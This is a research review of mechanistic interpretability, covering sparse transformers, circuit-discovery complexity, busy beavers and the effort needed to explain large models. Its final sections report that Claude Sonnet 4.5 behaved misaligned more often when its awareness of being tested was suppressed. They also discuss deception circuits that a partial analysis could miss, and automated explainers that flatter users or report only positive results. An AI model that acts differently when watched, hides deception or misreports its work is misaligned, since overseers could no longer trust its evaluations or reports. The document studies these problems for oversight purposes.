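Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied single weights from the MLP blocks without choosing any tasks. To find the inputs on which a weight matters, they set it to zero and recorded where in a body of text the model's predictions changed most. A language model read these passages and wrote up to 100 candidate rules, each a short program that predicts from the nearby tokens whether the weight matters. One rule picks out the Python keywords "import" and "from".

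For a rule to count as good, restoring the weight only where the rule applies should recover at least 75% of the performance the model lost, and restoring it only everywhere else should recover at most 25%. The rule also may not apply to more than half of all positions, since a rule that covered every position would pass without explaining anything. It must meet these criteria on ten samples of text that weren't used to write it.

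| Model | Nonzero weights that pass |
|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code (Gao and colleagues) | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories (Drori) | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories (Drori) | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70M) | 0.4% |

The two models trained on simple stories are the fairest to compare because they share an architecture and training text. Sparse training increased the share of weights with a reliable rule about sixfold. This fits the view that entanglement causes opacity, since a weight that serves many unrelated purposes is unlikely to have one short rule. The four models ranked in the same order when other language models wrote the rules.

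Most of the nonzero weights still failed, even in the sparse models. The paper's abstract gives pass rates of 12 to 31%, which are higher than those in its main results. Some of the failed weights may have a clear role that the rules cannot express, because the rules depend only on nearby tokens and cannot capture, for example, whether a phrase refers to a person. The rules also specify when a weight matters but not what it contributes to the computation, so a network could remain unexplained even if all its weights passed.

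However, the method can refine an explanation that looked complete. One neuron in the Python model becomes active on numbers, and its nine nonzero input weights have different rules, including separate ones for numbers with one, two and three digits. Without the method, an investigator might have stopped at the label "detects digits".

### From sparse models to existing ones

Training sparse models takes too much computation to replace ordinary training. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of the same ability. Graphics chips are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, which the scattered zeros in sparse models prevent. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the units that multiply these blocks can perform about 989 trillion operations per second, against about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. Gao and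 colleagues also struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters, and they do not expect sparse models of this kind ever to match the most capable dense ones.

They therefore tried to link a sparse model to an existing dense one. They trained bridges, small networks that translate one model's activity into the other's, between corresponding layers of the two models. Training also rewarded correct predictions when a computation started in one model and finished in the other. One channel in the sparse model distinguishes double from single quotation marks. When the researchers changed this channel and carried the change across a bridge, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar experiment with the end of a line of code had a weaker effect.

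These experiments show that the sparse model's channels correspond to something the dense model uses, but not that the dense model computes its answer by the same circuit, because the change was made at one point and the dense model did the rest of the computation. The dense model had only four layers, and Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary. They suggest building a bridged model for a narrow but important kind of behaviour, such as deception, since covering everything a leading model does would take too many resources.

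Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, used less compute by modifying existing models. They gave the attention heads switches that can completely cut the link between two tokens. They then trained the models to use as few links as possible while keeping the prediction loss close to its original value. GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its links, and OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, kept 0.44%. The loss rose slightly, from 3.48 to about 3.50 in GPT-2 and from 2.25 to about 2.29 in OLMo.

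The modified models had simpler circuits. Explaining 90% of GPT-2's behaviour on a copying task took 61 attention heads before the change and 9 after it. Across tasks, the number of heads fell by a factor of 1.4 to 4.5, and the number of edges by a factor of 5 to 97. The change also helped with attribution graphs, which in their basic form do not explain why a head attends to a particular token. In GPT-2's answer to "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads carried most of the influence from "large" to "small" after the change, compared with more than forty before.

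This is the best evidence that sparsity can reduce entanglement in a model with billions of parameters. But Draye and colleagues made only the attention sparse, not the MLP blocks. Further training may also have replaced the original mechanism with a simpler one, in which case the new circuit explains the modified model, not the original. That circuit would still be useful to a developer willing to deploy the modified model.

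Ordinary models may also be less entangled than is often assumed. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues report that circuits built from the MLP neurons of dense language models are as sparse as those built from autoencoder features. If so, some of the apparent entanglement may come from the methods used to trace circuits. However, the finding compares two ways of describing a model, and a circuit can be equally sparse in both and still leave out much of what the model does.

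### Changing goals and modular circuits

Simon expected evolution to favour nearly decomposable systems. He imagined two watchmakers whose watches have 1,000 parts each. One builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, while the other has to start again after every interruption. If there is a 1% chance of interruption as each part is added, the second watchmaker takes about 4,000 times as long per watch. But artificial evolution often produces designs without clear subassemblies, such as Koza's loudspeaker filter. A genetic algorithm scores complete candidates, so it never has to leave a design half-built.

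Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon proposed another explanation of modularity in 2005, in *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs*. They evolved simulated circuits of logic gates with four inputs, $x$, $y$, $z$ and $w$. One goal was to compute

$$(x \ \mathrm{XOR}\ y)\ \mathrm{AND}\ (z \ \mathrm{XOR}\ w),$$

where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. When this goal stayed the same throughout, evolution found circuits that worked but had no clear division into modules. In other runs, Kashtan and Alon switched the goal every 20 generations between this formula and the same formula with OR in place of AND. The circuits then evolved separate modules for the two XORs and a third that combined their results.

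The changing goals favoured modules because a modular circuit can adapt by altering only its last few gates, while a circuit that mixes the two halves may need changes throughout. Kashtan and Alon obtained similar results with small neural networks that had to recognise patterns on the left and right of a tiny image. When they held the goal constant again, the modular circuits tended to lose their modular structure, because many non-modular solutions worked just as well.

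Both kinds of run in these experiments used the same type of gate and the same formula, so the difference in entanglement came from the history of selection. A language model also learns many tasks with shared components, but its training mixes the tasks instead of alternating between them, and so may not create the same pressure towards separate modules.

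## Task complexity and the complexity of the solution found

Kashtan and Alon's circuits all computed much the same short formula, but only some of them split into modules. An investigator therefore cannot infer how complicated a particular solution is from how complicated the task is. The length of the shortest description gives a common measure for comparing the two.

### The shortest description

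In the 1960s, the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov proposed measuring the complexity of a string of symbols by the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. This length is the string's Kolmogorov complexity. A million repetitions of "01" have a low complexity, because one line of code prints them all. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity close to a million bits, because nothing much shorter than the record itself will reproduce it. If $U$ is the programming language and $|p|$ is the length of a program $p$ in bits, the complexity of a string $x$ is

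$$K(x) = \min\{\,|p| : U(p) = x\,\}.$$

Using a different programming language changes the result by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates between the two languages. This hardly matters for a string of a billion bits, but it can matter for a circuit described by 1,800 bits.

Task complexity and solution complexity apply Kolmogorov complexity to behaviour instead of strings. No algorithm can calculate Kolmogorov complexity for every string. A successful explanation sets an upper limit, in bits, on a system's solution complexity, but a failed attempt doesn't set a lower limit, because the investigators may have overlooked a shorter description. It is therefore easier to refute than to confirm the claim that ARC's 432-parameter network is hard to explain because its solution is complex.

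### Simple tasks, awkward solutions

A Python expression of about 40 characters gives the position of the second-largest number in a list. At 8 bits per character, that is about 300 bits, although the expression relies on the language's built-in sorting. The weights of the 432-parameter network take up 13,824 bits. The network's solution complexity probably lies between these figures, but nobody knows where.

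The Python expression is also an imperfect description of the network, because it never makes the network's mistakes. The network is wrong 4.7% of the time. Unless someone finds a pattern in the mistakes, recording which answers are wrong costs an average of

$$-0.953\log_2 0.953 - 0.047\log_2 0.047 \approx 0.27 \text{ bits per input.}$$

After about 50,000 inputs, these corrections would take up more space than the weights.

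The task of telling two tones apart is equally easy to specify for circuits with and without a clock. Thompson's circuit had no clock, but the one step that he and Layzell could not explain could still have a short description. If a slowly leaking charge turns out to be responsible, a sentence and a time constant might be enough to describe the step, and the circuit's solution would be fairly simple.

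Sorting the report's main examples by task and by what investigators have explained gives four cases:

| Case | Examples | State of understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Simple task, explained solution | Addition modulo 113; second-largest of two numbers | A short formula closely imitates the addition network; ARC considers its ten-parameter network fully understood |
| Simple task, unexplained solution | Second-largest of ten numbers; telling two tones apart | Most of the network's neurons have no clear role; one physical step in the evolved circuit is unknown |
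| Complex task, single mechanisms explained | Predicting text or code: continuing a repeated sequence, choosing between two names, closing a quotation mark | Local explanations, most with known gaps |
| Complex task taken whole | Predicting text in general | Nobody has a full explanation of any large model |

Task complexity cannot explain the difference between the first two rows, since a line of code can perform each task in them, given a clock for the tones. The third row gives only limited support to the idea that complex tasks can have clear solutions, because each behaviour listed there is a simple task, which is partly why researchers chose it. Nobody has yet explained how a system performs a task that has no short procedure, such as judging whether an essay is persuasive.

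### Length and difficulty

There is an argument that hard tasks force opacity. If performing a task well requires a billion bits of information, any accurate description of a system that does so must contain at least a billion bits, which is more than anyone can keep in mind.

The argument is right about length, but a long description can consist entirely of easy parts, as a telephone directory does. Descriptions of equal length can also differ greatly in difficulty. A table matching 200 countries with their capitals takes about $200\log_2 200 \approx 1{,}500$ bits, nearly as many as Thompson's circuit, but a schoolchild can read it.

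In 1988, the physicist Charles Bennett proposed a measure called logical depth, which captures part of the difference. A string's logical depth is roughly the time that its shortest program, or one almost as short, takes to print it. The table of capitals needs a long program but is shallow, because the program can do little more than copy it out. The first million digits of pi are deeper, because the short program that prints them has to calculate for some time.

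Language certainly adds length, because a model that answers questions about people, places and books has to store many facts, most of which cannot be deduced from the others. It also has to learn irregular spellings, idioms and names. Language adds difficulty as well, because text includes proofs, computer programs and plans, and predicting the next line of a proof may require some of the reasoning behind it. The relative proportions of length and difficulty are unknown. The mechanisms that researchers have explained so far mostly involve a few short steps, so they provide little evidence about the difficult part.

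Even shallow facts can be hard to find inside a network, because training does not have to store them in order and on separate lines, as a directory does. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied how a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters recalls which sport an athlete plays. They traced the recall to a few early MLP layers but could not work out how the neurons in those layers perform it. They suggested that a lookup of unrelated facts may have no meaningful intermediate steps. If so, the length of the task makes the model opaque indirectly, by leading training to pack many facts into the same weights. An investigator could still answer many practical questions by treating the layers as a table and reading out its entries.

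### Busy beavers

Small size does not guarantee that a system is easy to understand. The clearest evidence comes from Turing machines, which are minimal models of a computer. Such a machine has an endless tape of cells, each holding a 0 or a 1, and a head that reads one cell at a time. For each of the machine's states and each symbol, a table gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. The machine halts if it reaches an entry that is blank. With $n$ states there are $2n$ entries, and each is either blank or one of $4n$ instructions, so the number of possible machines is

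$$(4n+1)^{2n}.$$

For five states this is about 16.7 trillion, which means that 44 bits are enough to specify any one of them.

In 1962, the mathematician Tibor Radó asked how long an $n$-state Turing machine can run on a tape of 0s and still halt. The maximum number of steps is called the busy beaver value $S(n)$. The first four values are 1, 6, 21 and 107. In 2024, an online collaboration proved that the fifth is 47,176,870. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes the proof, which a computer has checked in full.

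After duplicates and irrelevant cases were discarded, the proof had to establish whether each of 181,385,789 machines ever halts. A program that runs each machine for a while and looks for repeating patterns settled 96.7% of them. For nearly all the others, the proof uses a set of tape patterns that includes the starting tape but no halting pattern, and that no step of the machine can leave. Such a machine must run forever, even if nobody knows exactly what it does. This resembles Thompson and Layzell's argument that the evolved circuit is unlikely to go wrong because its logic resets in every cycle.

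Thirteen machines, each with a table of ten entries, needed individual proofs. One of them settles into a loop only after about $5 \times 10^{51}$ steps. Another keeps a list of numbers on its tape and changes them in a complicated way, and the formal proof that it never halts is almost 7,000 lines long.

### Antihydra

With six states, even the method of individual proofs has failed so far. The best-known obstacle is Antihydra, a machine that 56 bits can specify, fewer than two ordinary network weights take up. BusyBeaverWiki's *Antihydra* gives a short program with the same behaviour. It starts with the number 8 and repeatedly adds half of the current number, rounded down:

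$$8,\ 12,\ 18,\ 27,\ 40,\ 60,\ 90,\ 135,\ \ldots$$

A counter starts at 0. It goes up by 2 for every even number and down by 1 for every odd one. The program halts if the counter reaches −1, which happens only if odd numbers have appeared more than twice as often as even ones.

There is a good reason to expect that it never will. If odd and even numbers were as random as coin tosses, the counter would rise by half a point per step on average. Let $P(n)$ be the chance that it ever falls to −1 from its present value $n$. The next step leads to $n+2$ or $n-1$ with equal probability, so

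$$P(n) = \tfrac12 P(n+2) + \tfrac12 P(n-1), \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad P(n) = \left(\frac{\sqrt5-1}{2}\right)^{n+1} \approx 0.618^{\,n+1}.$$

Enthusiasts have followed the sequence for about 275 billion steps, and by then the counter had passed 137 billion. From that point, the chance of ever halting would be less than one in $10^{28{,}000{,}000{,}000}$.

But each number determines the next, so the numbers are not random like coin tosses. A proof would have to rule out an unlikely pattern among them, and the problem closely resembles the Collatz problem, the unsolved question about halving even numbers and tripling odd ones. Blanchard and colleagues warn that bad probabilistic models can predict that a machine will certainly halt when it provably runs forever. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* states that determining the sixth busy beaver value requires solving a problem of this kind.

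Antihydra's rule has been restated in a form that is easy to follow, but no one has been able to prove whether the machine stops. ARC's approach treats influences as unrelated by default, so under that approach the coin-toss argument is a reasonable explanation of why the machine keeps running, though a mathematician who requires a proof would reject it.

Slightly larger machines can encode famous problems. One with 25 states halts only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, meaning that some even number above 2 is not the sum of two primes. By the formula above, its table takes about 333 bits, about as many as the weights of ARC's ten-parameter network. Another machine has 748 states, and its table takes about 17,000 bits, slightly more than the weights of the 432-parameter network. It halts only if the standard axioms of set theory contradict one another. If they are consistent, it runs forever,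 but this cannot be proved from those axioms.

### What trained systems share with busy beavers

These machines are a worst case by design. Most are easy to analyze, as the 96.7% shows, but finding $S(n)$ requires determining whether every machine of a given size ever halts, so a single unresolved one blocks the answer. The machines also have unlimited time and tape.

A trained network normally performs a fixed number of steps. The 432-parameter network updates its neurons ten times and stops, so nobody needs to prove that it halts. Training also adjusts the network in small steps, each of which has to improve the score a little, and tests it on many inputs. A solution that works only through a sequence of coincidences would be hard to reach this way. Both points make something like Antihydra less likely inside a single pass through a network, though they don't prove that trained solutions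 are simple.

The resemblance is closer when a language model writes a long text, because each new token becomes part of its input and the process can continue for as long as memory allows. Asking whether the model will ever produce a certain output is then rather like asking whether a machine will halt. Trained networks and busy beavers were also both produced by searches that did not favour methods people can follow. Blanchard and colleagues call their machines "algorithms in the wild".

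Results about all possible systems need careful interpretation for the same reason. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) proposes a formal goal for explaining circuits in the brain and shows that, under certain assumptions, no algorithm can achieve it for every system. It also describes standard systems for which reverse engineering works.

### The cost of explaining one decision

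If a network has a finite number of possible inputs, one can in principle answer any question about its behaviour by trying them all, but there may be too many to try. With $n$ yes-or-no inputs there are $2^n$ combinations, which is about a million for 20 inputs and more than the number of atoms in the observable universe for 300. Complexity theorists call a problem tractable if some method solves every case in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as $n^2$. Nobody knows such a method for any NP-hard problem, and most experts believe that none exists.

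*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) uses this theory to compare three kinds of classifier: decision diagrams, perceptrons, and ordinary networks with several layers of ReLU neurons. A decision diagram is a flow chart of yes-or-no questions that never repeats a question along a path. A perceptron is a single neuron that answers yes if a weighted sum of its inputs reaches a threshold.

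| Question | Decision diagram | Perceptron | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change to this input that would alter the decision? | Tractable | Tractable | NP-complete |
| What is the smallest part of this input that guarantees the decision? | NP-complete | Tractable | Harder still |
| If some inputs are fixed, how many ways of filling in the rest give a yes? | Tractable | #P-complete | #P-complete |

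NP-complete problems are the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check, and #P-complete problems are the corresponding counting problems, which experts believe to be harder. The table supports the common belief that multilayer networks are harder to interpret than decision diagrams or perceptrons. It does not rank decision diagrams against perceptrons, because each is easier for one of the questions.

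Entanglement explains the perceptron's advantage in the first question. Suppose a perceptron has three active inputs with weights 5, 3 and 1, which total 9, and outputs yes if the total is at least 4. Switching off the input with weight 5 leaves 4, which is still enough, but switching off the input with weight 3 as well leaves 1. Flipping the output to no therefore takes two changes, and sorting the weights is enough to find them, even with a million inputs. In a multilayer network, the effect of one change can depend on all the others, so ranking the inputs by their individual effects no longer works.

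Barceló and colleagues prove that the multilayer case is hard by building logic gates from neurons. If $x$ and $y$ are 0 or 1, then $\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ computes NOT and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+y-1)$ computes AND. A network can therefore encode any logical puzzle, and a general method for explaining its decisions would have to solve the puzzle. The proof shows that such networks exist, but not that training on ordinary tasks produces them.

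Depth also makes a difference. All the problems listed as hard for multilayer networks remain hard with only a few layers, but Barceló and colleagues used a finer measure of difficulty to show that finding the smallest change is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6. Their result relies on an unproven but plausible assumption and a limit on the precision of the weights, and it does not establish a difference between 6 layers and 12.

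The counting question is close to ARC's problem of estimating a network's accuracy, since both concern the share of inputs that lead to a certain output. Random sampling gives that share to within a percentage point with little computation. But for multilayer networks, Barceló and colleagues rule out, again under standard assumptions, any efficient estimate whose error is small relative to the share itself. If one input in a trillion triggers some behaviour, sampling will almost certainly miss it. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) notes that nobody has studied the counting versions of the security problems it covers, although the answers to several practical questions are proportions.

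### The cost of finding a circuit

These questions concern inputs, whereas mechanistic interpretability looks for parts of the network. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, analysed how hard it is to find circuits in multilayer networks. They asked, for example, whether some set of at most $k$ neurons can reproduce the network's output when all the others are ablated.

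This problem is NP-complete for a single input, and harder still if the circuit has to match the network on every possible input. Checking a proposed circuit on one input takes one run of the network, but checking it on all inputs may require trying them all. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains why circuits that pass tests on chosen examples often fail on others, as some did in Drori's experiments.

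Circuit discovery remains hard even when the search is limited to small circuits. For some NP-complete problems, the number of steps grows quickly with the solution size $k$ but only in proportion to the size $N$ of the whole system, for instance as $2^kN$. With $k = 12$ and $N = 1{,}000$ neurons, this would be about 4 million steps, and doubling the network would double the work. Adolfi and colleagues show that circuit discovery almost certainly has no method that scales this way, even for shallow networks. Trying every set of 12 neurons out of 1,000 means testing about $2\times10^{27}$ sets, and doubling the network multiplies that number by more than 4,000. Adolfi and colleagues also rule out efficient methods that guarantee a circuit close to the smallest possible size.

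The worst case remains even when connections are sparse. Sharma (2020), in *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits*, proved that, in models of biological circuits, finding the smallest sufficient set of neurons is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. This holds even if each neuron has a limited number of connections and the weights come from a small fixed set. A few connections per neuron can still link every part of a circuit through long chains.

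Some weaker problems are easy, however, such as finding a sufficient circuit and at least one neuron it needs. Suppose a network gives its usual answer with every neuron on but not with every neuron off. If the neurons are ablated one at a time, in any order, then at some point ablating one more makes the network stop giving that answer. Binary search finds such a point in about ten runs for 1,000 neurons. The neurons still on just before that point form a sufficient circuit, and the circuit needs the neuron that is ablated next, but hundreds of the others may be unnecessary.

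Adolfi and colleagues argue that common discovery methods, which remove components one at a time if the effect is small, actually solve this easier problem. That would explain why the circuits these methods find often include parts that do nothing. Checking suspected backup parts is also tractable. If an investigator suspects that ten heads can replace one another, testing every combination takes at most 1,024 ablations per input, whatever the model's size.

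### Worst cases and trained networks

A problem can be intractable in the worst case but manageable in most cases that arise in practice. The standard NP-complete problem is satisfiability, which is deciding whether any assignment of true and false makes a logical formula true. Yet modern software often solves practical instances with hundreds of thousands of variables by exploiting their regularities. Adolfi and colleagues suggest translating the search for a circuit on a given input into a satisfiability problem so that researchers can use the same software. This translation is not available for circuits that must work on every input.

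Researchers disagree about whether trained networks have helpful regularities. Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far is against it, and cite circuits that are unfaithful or vary with the settings of the search. But those failures could have other causes, such as a poor choice of ablation or too few test inputs. The 12-node circuit for closing a quotation mark suggests that training can sometimes produce a structure that ordinary search methods can find, at least when most weights are zero. Barceló and colleagues themselves call for a less pessimistic analysis, based on the properties that determine how much computation is needed in practice.

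Most of the theorems also require a circuit to give exactly the same output as the network. Interpretability researchers usually accept an approximation, such as a circuit that reproduces 87% of GPT-2 small's preference for the right name. Adolfi and colleagues leave open whether allowing approximate outputs would make the search easier.

Search time also doesn't explain why the 432-parameter network is still opaque. It has 16 neurons, so a laptop could test all 65,536 subsets of them on a sample of inputs. Keane found that almost every ablation damages the network's accuracy, so the smallest accurate circuit is probably most of the network. After finding that circuit, an investigator would still need to work out what its parts do together.

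## What follows for scaling interpretability

The evidence doesn't settle whether language models can be fully explained. Nobody has fully explained even the 432-parameter network, although a laptop can search every subset of its 16 neurons. Researchers have found some mechanisms in Chinchilla and Claude 3.5 Haiku, but these findings don't show that hard work would be enough to explain the rest.

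### From a hundred parts to billions

The pessimistic argument runs as follows:

1. A system of a hundred parts resisted explanation.
2. Larger systems are harder to explain.
3. Therefore nobody can explain a system with billions of parts.

The 432-parameter network shows that a small system can be hard to explain fully, even when anyone can inspect every number in it. Thompson's circuit also seems to support the claim about a hundred parts, but it is a weaker example, because he and Layzell were missing a physical quantity they could not measure, and a network on a computer has no such quantity.

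Larger systems usually take more total work to interpret because they contain more mechanisms. The evidence is mixed on whether each mechanism is also harder to understand. The network that adds on a circle has about 500 times as many parameters as the one ARC failed to explain, yet a short formula can replace it.

The conclusion also changes what counts as understanding a large model. Researchers could not fully explain the small systems, so the argument shows at most that nobody will fully explain a large one. Local explanations are still possible, and some already exist.

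AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion without relying on evolved circuits. It compares AI models to other complex systems, in which huge numbers of parts interact weakly. Meteorologists do not predict the weather by tracing molecules, and few psychologists explain a decision neuron by neuron. These examples are a good reason to look for the right level of description, but not to give up on explanation. The particles in Crutchfield and Mitchell's cellular automata are a higher-level description too, and they account for most of what the automata do. The article itself recommends studying higher-level patterns of activity across many neurons.

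The essay argues that the weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while a person can work with perhaps a kilobyte of explanation, a ratio of a billion to one. If so short a description captured the model, the model itself could presumably be much smaller. This is right about complete descriptions, but engineers can maintain a large operating system without remembering all of it because they can look up the part they need. Whether a long explanation of a network could be used this way depends on how entangled the network is.

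The essay's point about edge cases is harder to answer, because a short explanation describes the general pattern and omits the exceptions, which are often where a system does harm. Keane's simplification of the 432-parameter network and many of Drori's extracted circuits missed such exceptions.

The AI Frontiers essay also argues from the field's record. In 2021, for example, researchers found a convincing pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated one neuron of BERT, an early language model from Google. When they used a different set of sentences, the pattern disappeared. The Chinchilla study took months and only partly explained the attention heads it examined. The essay calls the returns so far "roughly nonexistent", which was harsh in May 2025 and is harder to defend after the work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

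### From some mechanisms to all of them

The optimistic argument is just as short:

1. Researchers have explained mechanisms in large models.
2. Their methods run on models of any size.
3. Therefore more effort will explain the rest.

Chris Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI, held a view close to this conclusion in 2019. Evan Hubinger (2019) reports in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* that Olah imagined translating a network into readable code that might be as long as the Linux kernel but would be faithful to the network. Olah thought people could produce this code with enough effort, if necessary by inspecting every neuron, because networks seem to learn meaningful features.

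The claim about explained mechanisms is true of local explanations, most of which have known gaps. These explanations are also a selected group, because researchers tend to choose behaviours that look manageable, and Lindsey and colleagues were satisfied with their graphs on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

A method can run on a large model without explaining much of it. Google DeepMind's interpretability team (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, reports that nothing broke when researchers applied sparse autoencoders to the largest models, but that the approximation error remains significant and shows no sign of going away. Compute is another limit. Barez and colleagues note that training cross-layer transcoders for a model with 9 billion parameters can take thousands of GPU hours, and they consider it intractable for now to train them for much larger models.

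The inference that more effort will explain the remaining mechanisms assumes that they resemble the ones already explained. If researchers have taken the easy cases first, the rest will be harder. They may also require new ideas. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) argues that current methods need conceptual as well as practical improvement.

Wei Dai, a reader of Hubinger's post, proposed a small test of Olah's view by asking whether anyone could produce a readable version of a 100-neuron network that solves a toy problem. Gabriel Goh, a member of Olah's team, replied that they were attempting this with a fairly sophisticated vision model. He suggested that the readable version should be able to replace the original without loss of accuracy. The formula for the addition network meets this standard, but researchers have no such replacement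 for the 16-neuron network or for any language model.

### Olah's curve

Both arguments assume that difficulty changes steadily with size or not at all. Olah suggested that interpretability might instead fall, rise and fall again as models get stronger.

As Hubinger describes it, the curve starts high because very simple models, such as linear regression, have coefficients that anyone can read. Somewhat stronger models are harder to interpret because they lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need and use confused ones instead. With more capacity the concepts become crisper, so the curve rises. Olah's example was InceptionV1, an image classifier that is easier to interpret than the older and weaker AlexNet. He expected the curve to turn down again around human-level performance, as models adopt concepts that are still crisp but unfamiliar to people. Hubinger doubted this final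 decline and thought it might disappear if the person examining the model had help from AI systems.

Olah called the post "a pretty accurate description" of his views, but he has since warned people not to take the graph too seriously. He drew it for a talk in about 2017 to convey a vague intuition. He still thinks models sometimes become harder to understand and then easier, but he describes his observations as qualitative and unsystematic. He also suspects there are several causes. He considers superposition the main cause in language models, which makes them quite different from vision models.

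The dip in the curve is called the "valley of confused abstractions", and researchers disagree about whether language models have one. One researcher pictured GPT-2 near the bottom and larger models on the way up. Another suspected that every language model so far has only gone deeper into the valley. A third had found a tiny network for modular addition very clean, and guessed that text suits tidy algorithms better than images do, because an image model must first use many parameters to turn pixels into features. It is also unclear where a given model belongs on the curve, because "strength" is not a single quantity. GPT-3, for example, already outperformed people in some respects and fell far short in others.

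Daniel Filan, reviewing Hubinger's post a year later, doubted the evidence for the rise. The concepts in strong image classifiers may look close to human ones, but he thought it hard to be confident that they are without knowing how the network constructs them. He added that even a simple concept can be difficult to recover, as neuroscientists find when they look for ordinary human concepts in the wiring of the brain.

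Zimmermann and colleagues tested nine networks, the oldest of which was GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1. People did not find the units in any of the eight newer networks easier to interpret than GoogLeNet's. So the improvement that Olah saw up to InceptionV1 did not continue, at least in single units. The experiment did not include AlexNet, so it did not test Olah's original comparison. None of this evidence is firm enough to support a forecast that stronger models will become easier to explain.

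### How much work it would take

A simple sum shows what the two arguments leave out. It is an illustration, not an estimate. Suppose a model contains $N$ circuits, each takes $c$ days to explain, and an investigator must also check $M$ pairs of circuits for interactions, at $k$ days per pair. The total work is

$$T = Nc + Mk.$$

Gao and colleagues needed about a day for each simple circuit in their small sparse models, so one day per circuit is an optimistic value of $c$ for a large model.

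If explaining one circuit takes a day, explaining 1,000 circuits separately takes one person four years, at 250 working days a year. But 1,000 circuits form 499,500 pairs, and if every pair also needs a day-long check, the total is about 2,000 years. The table shows how the number of checks depends on how many pairs matter.

| Pairs to check | With 1,000 circuits | With 1,000,000 circuits |
|---|---|---|
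| None | 0 | 0 |
| Each circuit with ten others | 5,000 | 5 million |
| 1% of all pairs | 4,995 | about 5 billion |
| All pairs | 499,500 | about 500 billion |

With 1,000 circuits, it hardly matters whether each one interacts with ten others or with 1% of the rest, since 1% is also about ten. With a million circuits, 1% is about 10,000, a thousand times as many. Whether the work stays manageable therefore depends on whether the number of partners per circuit stays roughly fixed as models grow, and nobody has measured this. The million-circuit case may be the more realistic one. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that the company expects a model to contain millions of circuits that interact in complex ways.

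The investigator also has to find out which pairs of circuits interact. Software could screen them. At one second per pair, one machine would get through the 499,500 pairs among a thousand circuits in about six days, but the 500 billion pairs among a million circuits would take ten thousand machines more than a year and a half. Backup parts could also require checking larger groups, and a thousand circuits form about 166 million groups of three.

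### What automation has achieved

By 2026, automated interpretability had moved beyond describing neurons and features. Barez and colleagues describe systems that explain what whole circuits do, as well as agents, language models that choose and run the analysis tools themselves. To test whether a model has a hidden gender bias, for instance, an agent could train a simple classifier to detect gender in the model's internal activity. It could then alter the activity along the direction the classifier uses and check whether the model's answers change. The DeepMind team counts investigations by agents among the field's successes.

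Whether the agents benefit from examining a model's internals is less clear. Barez and colleagues cite a 2026 finding that current mechanistic tools give the agents no clear advantage. One such tool is the activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. An agent can also learn a lot by prompting a model and observing its replies, so success at investigating a model's behaviour does not show that the agent has explained a mechanism.

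Automation reduces the time per circuit, but it introduces errors that people may not notice. Barez and colleagues warn that a language model may repeat systematic errors, report mainly positive results, or tailor its explanations to what the user seems to want. They propose that human experts review a random sample, such as 5% of the explanations. Suppose software explains 1,000 circuits and gets 50 wrong. A sample of 50 will contain two or three of the errors on average, which is enough to suggest a problem but leaves more than 45 errors in place. If the only error concerns the one dangerous circuit, the sample will miss it 95% of the time.

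Barez and colleagues therefore also recommend testing the software on mechanisms people already understand and on ones built to fool it. Small networks with known explanations would be useful for these tests.

### Finding a mechanism and ruling one out

Whether a missed circuit matters depends on what the investigator is trying to show. One example is enough to show that a model contains a harmful mechanism, but showing that it contains none requires an argument that covers every place where one could be.

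The work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the easier kind. According to the DeepMind team, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests had dropped to 0%, but it rose to about 8% when researchers suppressed the model's awareness of being tested. They needed only a direction derived from a single pair of contrasting prompts, so a very incomplete understanding was enough to show that the original result was misleading. But if the rate had stayed at 0%, the model would not have been proved safe, because the intervention was only partly effective.

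Barez and colleagues illustrate the harder task with a hypothetical safety team that examines 30% of a model's computation and finds no circuit for deception. If such a circuit existed and were equally likely to be in any part of the computation, the team would have had a 70% chance of missing it. The real chance could be higher, because investigators start with features whose descriptions sound relevant, and features with harmless descriptions can also contribute to deception. They also report that models trained to disclose hidden objectives can do so with high accuracy, but do not accept a model's own report as evidence that it has no such objective.

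Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Neel Nanda in July 2025, summarises a more modest aim of picking up 90% of the concepts a model is using 90% of the time, and filling the gaps with other techniques. If a monitor can recognise a concept but misses it one time in ten, independently each time, the chance of missing it three times in a row is $0.1^3$, or one in a thousand. Repetition doesn't help if the concept is among the 10% that the monitor cannot recognise. The aim is therefore better suited to finding habitual problems than to providing a guarantee. Nanda says, as quoted in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, that he sees no realistic prospect of the robust guarantees that some people want from interpretability.

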